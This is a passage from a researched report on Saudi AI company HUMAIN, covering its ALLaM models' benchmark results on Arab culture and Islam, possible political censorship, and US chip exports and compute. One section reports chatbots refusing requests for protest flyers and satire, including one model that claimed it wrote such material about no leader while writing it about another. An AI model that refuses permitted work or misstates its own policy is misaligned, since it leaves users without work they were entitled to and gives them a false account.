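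That score probably understates what ALLaM-7B has learned about customs. When Al Kautsar and colleagues turned ArabCulture into conversations, the model also scored close to chance, at 41.8%, while GPT-5 scored 94.3%. But ALLaM-7B's score rose to 50.6% when the prompt included each conversation's country and region. A model that had learned nothing about Arab customs wouldn't gain from that information. The researchers wrote their instructions in English and compared the probabilities the model gave each option instead of having it generate an answer, which may suit some models better than others. Still, several models of about the same size did far better under the same conditions.

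ALLaM did best on the test most specific to Saudi Arabia. *Saudi-Alignment Benchmark* (Alhassoun, Alkhanen and colleagues, 2025) contains 874 questions about the country, written using authoritative sources. ALLaM-7B scored within two points of GPT-4 and slightly above Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times its size. That fits what Amin told Middle East AI News before the launch, in *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*, about training ALLaM 34B for Arab culture "with a focus on Saudi Arabia".

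In *AraHalluEval* (2025), native speakers checked the answers and summaries of 12 models for made-up facts and departures from the source or the instructions. ALLaM had the fewest problems.

### Knowledge of Islam

HUMAIN's launch headline called its model "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage". *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 questions about the Quran, hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and Islamic law. ALLaM-7B came 23rd. It scored a respectable 71% on hadith but only 43% on the Quran. When asked for the text of a verse, given its chapter and number, it was right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 99% for GPT-5.

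HUMAIN Chat should do better than this because it has a larger model and can search the web. Fanar-Sadiq, a Qatari system, scored 94% on the Quran questions, and Abdelaal and colleagues think it benefited from searching Islamic sources. But the smaller model's result is evidence against the idea that a model gains deep religious knowledge just by training on a lot of Arabic.

The study also included 800 questions on which the four main schools of Sunni law disagree and every option is right according to one of them. The Arabic models leaned slightly towards the Hanafi school, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 leaned towards the Hanbali school, which Saudi courts have traditionally followed. Neither lean was strong enough to rule out chance. These results give no evidence that Saudi developers tried to give ALLaM a Saudi religious outlook.

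### Norms and politics

There is much less evidence about whether models follow cultural norms than about whether they know them. Alhassoun and colleagues found that ALLaM-7B did best on facts about Saudi Arabia, while general multilingual models did better on questions about Saudi cultural and ethical norms. This is the opposite of what one would expect from HUMAIN's marketing. Models also did worse when they had to write an answer than when they could choose one.

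Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a norm. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a filter for Arabic models that evaluates answers on a list of sensitive topics, which includes halal food and marriage but also male guardianship laws, secularism and Islamic government. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) likewise includes political conflicts and references to institutions under "Arabic cultural safety". A developer could train a model both to discuss religion respectfully and to defend the guardianship laws, and describe both as cultural alignment.

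In *Jais 3* (2026), the developers of Jais tested models with prompts on subjects that are sensitive in the Arab world, often claims about governments and political leaders. Jais-3-7B was "safer" than ALLaM-7B in every setting. That could mean ALLaM repeats more inflammatory claims, or is more willing to criticise rulers. The paper notes that judgments of safety here may depend on one's political perspective.

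When HUMAIN Chat launched, Bloomberg raised the possibility that it would comply with censorship requests from the Saudi government. Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot* called this "unquestionably true", but its evidence was about the country rather than the chatbot. The American organisation Freedom House gave Saudi Arabia 25 out of 100 for internet freedom in its 2024 report, where 100 is the most free.

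Nobody seems to have published a test of HUMAIN Chat on political questions. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* says the model handled "sensitive history queries" appropriately, but it doesn't quote them. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and none gave any information about him. A tester could similarly ask HUMAIN Chat about Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents killed in 2018. But the app opened only to people in Saudi Arabia, who have good reason not to ask about him under their own names.

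The nearest evidence comes from a July 2026 report by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* covers ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but not ALLaM. The Board asked each model for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these, including Saudi Arabia, actively punish such criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about those five and 14% of requests about the freer places.

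The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Its refusals sometimes included a claim that it didn't write such things about any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro refused four of the five about the Crown Prince. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer or poem about anyone. The Oversight Board couldn't tell whether the refusals came from training data, safety training or deliberate policy.

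It also used only English questions, which may matter a good deal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused questions about political figures most often when the questions were in Arabic. Some of those refusals may have been statements that the model had no information about the person.

The Board's results give HUMAIN's defenders a better reply than the general point that every model carries its makers' values. Gizmodo makes that general point, noting that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "skewed towards Western views" and that the Trump administration has set ideological conditions for AI companies that want federal contracts. The Board found that some American models protect the Crown Prince more than they protect the US president, so a Saudi who switches from HUMAIN Chat to an American chatbot won't necessarily escape the problem.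 But people can test American models from anywhere and move to one that refuses less. HUMAIN, a Saudi state company chaired by the Crown Prince, has much more reason to protect him, and outsiders have so far had little chance to check whether it does.

humain-m3 may be easier to check. It could carry Chinese limits on speech from its base model as well as any Saudi ones that HUMAIN adds. HUMAIN reported the 89.37% before finishing the model's safety training, so the figure says nothing about how the model will treat politics. Once the weights are out, researchers abroad could put the same political questions to humain-m3 and MiniMax-M3, in Arabic, and see what changed.

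## What the American chips have to do with the models

HUMAIN's models come partly from Riyadh and partly from China, but the AI chips it has announced all come from American companies. HUMAIN and the chipmakers often present the chips and the models as one project. In its forum announcement, NVIDIA (2025) described the planned data centres as infrastructure for "training and deploying sovereign AI models at scale".

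### What HUMAIN agreed to buy, and what arrived

Companies usually give the size of an AI data centre in megawatts, the electrical power its computers can draw. Nvidia's forum deal was for up to 500 megawatts over five years, with "several hundred thousand" GPUs. The first phase was to be a supercomputer with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and HUMAIN agreed to spend up to $10 billion on another 500 megawatts over the same period. Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, also announced a collaboration at the forum. In October, Qualcomm (2025) said HUMAIN was "targeting" 200 megawatts of inference systems under the collaboration, starting in 2026.

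Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reports that the US Commerce Department issued guidance in the week of the forum requiring its approval for the Gulf deals. The department approved a first batch of chip exports on 19 November 2025. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that the company met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". On the same day, HUMAIN (2025) announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs within three years. The licence covered about 6% of that number, though some of the 600,000 were to go to data centres in the United States, and chips used there need no export licence.

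Much less was running by late 2026. AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that its MI355X chips were serving customers in Saudi Arabia. Amin expected HUMAIN to deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs by the end of the year, according to MENA Startup Digest's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN Bring Largest AMD Inference Cluster Outside US Online*. HUMAIN had also received 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators, an older type than those in the October plan. Middle East AI News reported in September that HUMAIN had opened a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips, which are closely related to the GB300, and planned to expand it to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027.

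The 18,000-chip supercomputer doesn't seem to be running yet. In October HUMAIN planned 14 megawatts for about 6,000 B300s, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that rate 18,000 chips would need about 42 megawatts, more than HUMAIN plans for its whole Nvidia cloud by mid-2027. The first phase is probably late, unless HUMAIN has set those chips aside for another customer.

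### How much computing the Arabic models took

SDAIA trained its 2024 models before any of these deals. Bari and colleagues had between 128 and 1,024 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, and estimate that the training took 5 million GPU hours, or about 200 days on 1,024 chips. ALLaM 34B came later and used about 4,000 GPUs by Amin's account, but HUMAIN released it twelve weeks before the Commerce Department approved the chips. So the ALLaM models depended on fairly small numbers of American chips, and not on the ones from the forum.

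A common rule of thumb gives the computing a training run needs:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per weight to predict a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Active weights are the ones a model uses for each token. The largest ALLaM uses all 70 billion of its weights, while humain-m3 uses only about 23 billion.

- 70B ALLaM: 6 × 70 billion × 600 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations
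- humain-m3, Arabic training: 6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations

The Arabic training of humain-m3 therefore took a little over half as much computing as the older model's, though humain-m3 is six times as large.

Converting operations into time requires an assumed speed for each chip. SDAIA's A100s managed 135 to 167 trillion operations a second, and the table uses 150 trillion. For the GB300, it uses an assumed 1,000 trillion, about 40% of the chip's theoretical peak at the 16-bit precision common in training.

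| Training | Operations | On 1,024 A100s | On 18,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B ALLaM, 600 billion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 19 days | 4 hours |
| humain-m3, 1 trillion Arabic tokens | 1.4 × 10²³ | 10 days | 2 hours |
| All of SDAIA's 5 million GPU hours | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 203 days | 42 hours |
| MiniMax-M3 itself, about 100 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 years | 9 days |

Except for SDAIA's 5 million hours, these times leave out experiments and failed runs. By the same rule, the main training runs of SDAIA's four models add up to about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a quarter of what its chips could have done in those hours. Experiments, restarts and later training presumably took up most of the rest. But even if the 70B model needed five times as long as the table shows, the new chips would finish training it within a day.

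The conclusion also doesn't depend on the assumed speed. Even if the GB300s ran no faster than SDAIA's old A100s, all 18,000 could train the 70B model in 26 hours. In practice, nobody would spread such a small job over that many chips, because the chips would spend too much time exchanging data. At the assumed speed, about a thousand could do it in three days.

HUMAIN did not need the forum's chips to make Arabic models like its current ones, but it would need them to make its own equivalent of MiniMax-M3. NVIDIA says that model was trained on about 100 trillion tokens, including images and video. That is roughly a hundred times as many as in the Arabic stage that followed. Training on SDAIA's 1,024 A100s would have taken almost three years, by which time the model would have been obsolete. With 18,000 GB300s the main run becomes feasible, though HUMAIN would still need the data and the researchers.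 A Saudi base model of that size would make the claim "built in Saudi Arabia" much stronger.

### Who uses the capacity

Most of the capacity HUMAIN has announced is for other companies. Fortune reported a deal to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (Dent, 2026) lists a 250-megawatt data centre with the American cloud company Together AI and a 50-megawatt "AI zone" with Amazon. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of the 84 megawatts in HUMAIN's October plan with Nvidia are for an unnamed American customer, which leaves 34 for HUMAIN's own cloud.

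HUMAIN also rents out much of that cloud. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce was one of the first customers for the Nvidia service, which it uses for inspections, business registration and detecting fraud. HUMAIN said in September that customers were already using more than 90% of the capacity, which doesn't leave much for training Arabic models. HUMAIN rents out the AMD systems too, for both training and inference.

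When HUMAIN announced the AMD venture in May 2025, Amin called it "an open invitation to the world's innovators", and HUMAIN said startups, companies and governments could use it to train and run their own models.

The company's borrowing also suggests that it expects to host far more than its own models. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend it up to $293 million for about 25 megawatts of GPUs, and up to $373 million for power lines and substations that could supply 1,000 megawatts. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reads this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips.

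HUMAIN's best reply is that a model is trained once but needs computing power for every conversation. HUMAIN wants to reach 400 million Arabic speakers, and their conversations can stay in the kingdom only if the chips are there too.

By a rough estimate, 400 million daily users of ALLaM 34B would need about 16,000 chips, and more at peak hours. Inference takes about two operations per active weight for each token, and the estimate assumes that each user gets through 5,000 tokens a day, counting both questions and answers. It also assumes that each chip performs 100 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the training figure, because fetching weights from memory slows it down when it produces text one token at a time. Each day's use would take about as much computing as the whole Arabic training of humain-m3.

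So the reply works for the audience HUMAIN hopes to have. By the same calculation, the 300,000 active users that Amin reported in October 2025 would need about a dozen chips, even if they all used the app every day. The app may have grown a lot since then, but it would need to grow more than a thousandfold to use all the chips in the first Nvidia shipment. The argument for local capacity is more convincing for ministries and banks, which may be unable to send their data abroad and may run much heavier tasks than a chat.

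### Which chips run HUMAIN Chat and HUMAIN Node

HUMAIN doesn't seem to have said which chips run either service. HUMAIN Chat can't have started on the US-licensed chips, because it opened before Washington granted the licence. Qualcomm's chips are a good candidate for its current hardware. They are made for inference, and Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators* reports that the companies' partnership integrates ALLaM with Qualcomm's technology. But that could mean a product for business customers rather than the public app. HUMAIN also has a deal with Groq, another American maker of inference chips.

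HUMAIN Node could run humain-m3 on either its Nvidia or its AMD systems, which HUMAIN said were live within days of the model. A server with eight B300s or eight MI355Xs has about 2,300 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model's 850 gigabytes of weights would fit on one machine. Nvidia has published a guide for developers running MiniMax-M3 on its Blackwell chips. Since all of HUMAIN's known chip suppliers are American and Amin has ruled out Huawei, humain-m3 is very likely a Chinese-built model running on American chips.

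In November 2025 HUMAIN planned to train HUMAIN Chat with Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models and training tools. If it went ahead, later versions of the chatbot could draw on the American company's models as well as its hardware.

### American chips and a Chinese supplier

HUMAIN didn't say in its announcement where MiniMax trained humain-m3 or on whose chips. The simplest guess is that MiniMax used the computers it already had, since it had just finished training M3 on a hundred times as many tokens. The job was also small enough to run on about a thousand rented chips almost anywhere. MiniMax could also have used HUMAIN's own data centres, but HUMAIN's AMD and Nvidia services went live only around the time of the announcement, so most of the training would have had to happen before they opened to customers.

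Where MiniMax trained the model matters because the United States restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. The conditions on HUMAIN's licence might matter a great deal if MiniMax's engineers used American chips in Riyadh, but the licence has little to do with the model if they trained it in China. The Commerce Department hasn't published those conditions in detail, and Hawkins's sources in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* declined to describe the specific security conditions. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, has urged the department's export bureau to clarify what it requires of Saudi and Emirati firms.

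The promise that Amin described to Bloomberg covered equipment from Huawei, so HUMAIN didn't break it by getting a model from MiniMax. American officials may have asked for other promises about Chinese users or software, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

Washington has since tightened the rules on Chinese access to American chips. In June 2026 officials worried that Chinese firms had bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad, and issued guidance to stop the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). A rule on remote use took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

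That rule came too late to affect the Arabic training of humain-m3, which MiniMax had finished by September. It could affect a successor, depending on who trains it. If MiniMax trained the next model in HUMAIN's data centre, HUMAIN would be supplying a Chinese company with computing power, and would probably need a licence if the amount counted as significant. If MiniMax handed over the weights and HUMAIN's staff trained them, the rule probably wouldn't apply, because the user of the computing power would be Saudi. It probably wouldn't apply to running humain-m3 for Saudi customers either. The rule therefore gives HUMAIN a practical reason to do its own training.

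American officials don't seem to have publicly objected to humain-m3. The closest thing to an official reaction came from Dent, a former Pentagon director for the Gulf, who wrote the day after the announcement. She thought that week's Saudi deals were good for the United States overall because most were with American companies. But she wanted further access to depend on monitoring how the Saudis use the technology and on "enforceable limitations on Chinese access". She also argued that Washington should worry about American technology helping Chinese models spread, as well as chips leaking to China.

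The Commerce Department says it wants to export "the American AI technology stack", and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the chip approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy". A Saudi developer who runs humain-m3 on Nvidia hardware uses only the chips from that stack, and users never see them. This is a problem for a policy that is partly about influence.

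So far HUMAIN doesn't seem to have faced serious consequences. It announced its expansion with Nvidia seven weeks after humain-m3, though the largest parts still needed final agreements. Washington would also find it awkward to object on principle, since it approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China itself in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). HUMAIN may instead face slower access to chips later. The UAE has publicly made the United States its primary technology partner, and in return Washington has eased export controls and cleared some Emirati entities to receive advanced chips. A similar arrangement for Saudi Arabia was still only Dent's proposal in September.
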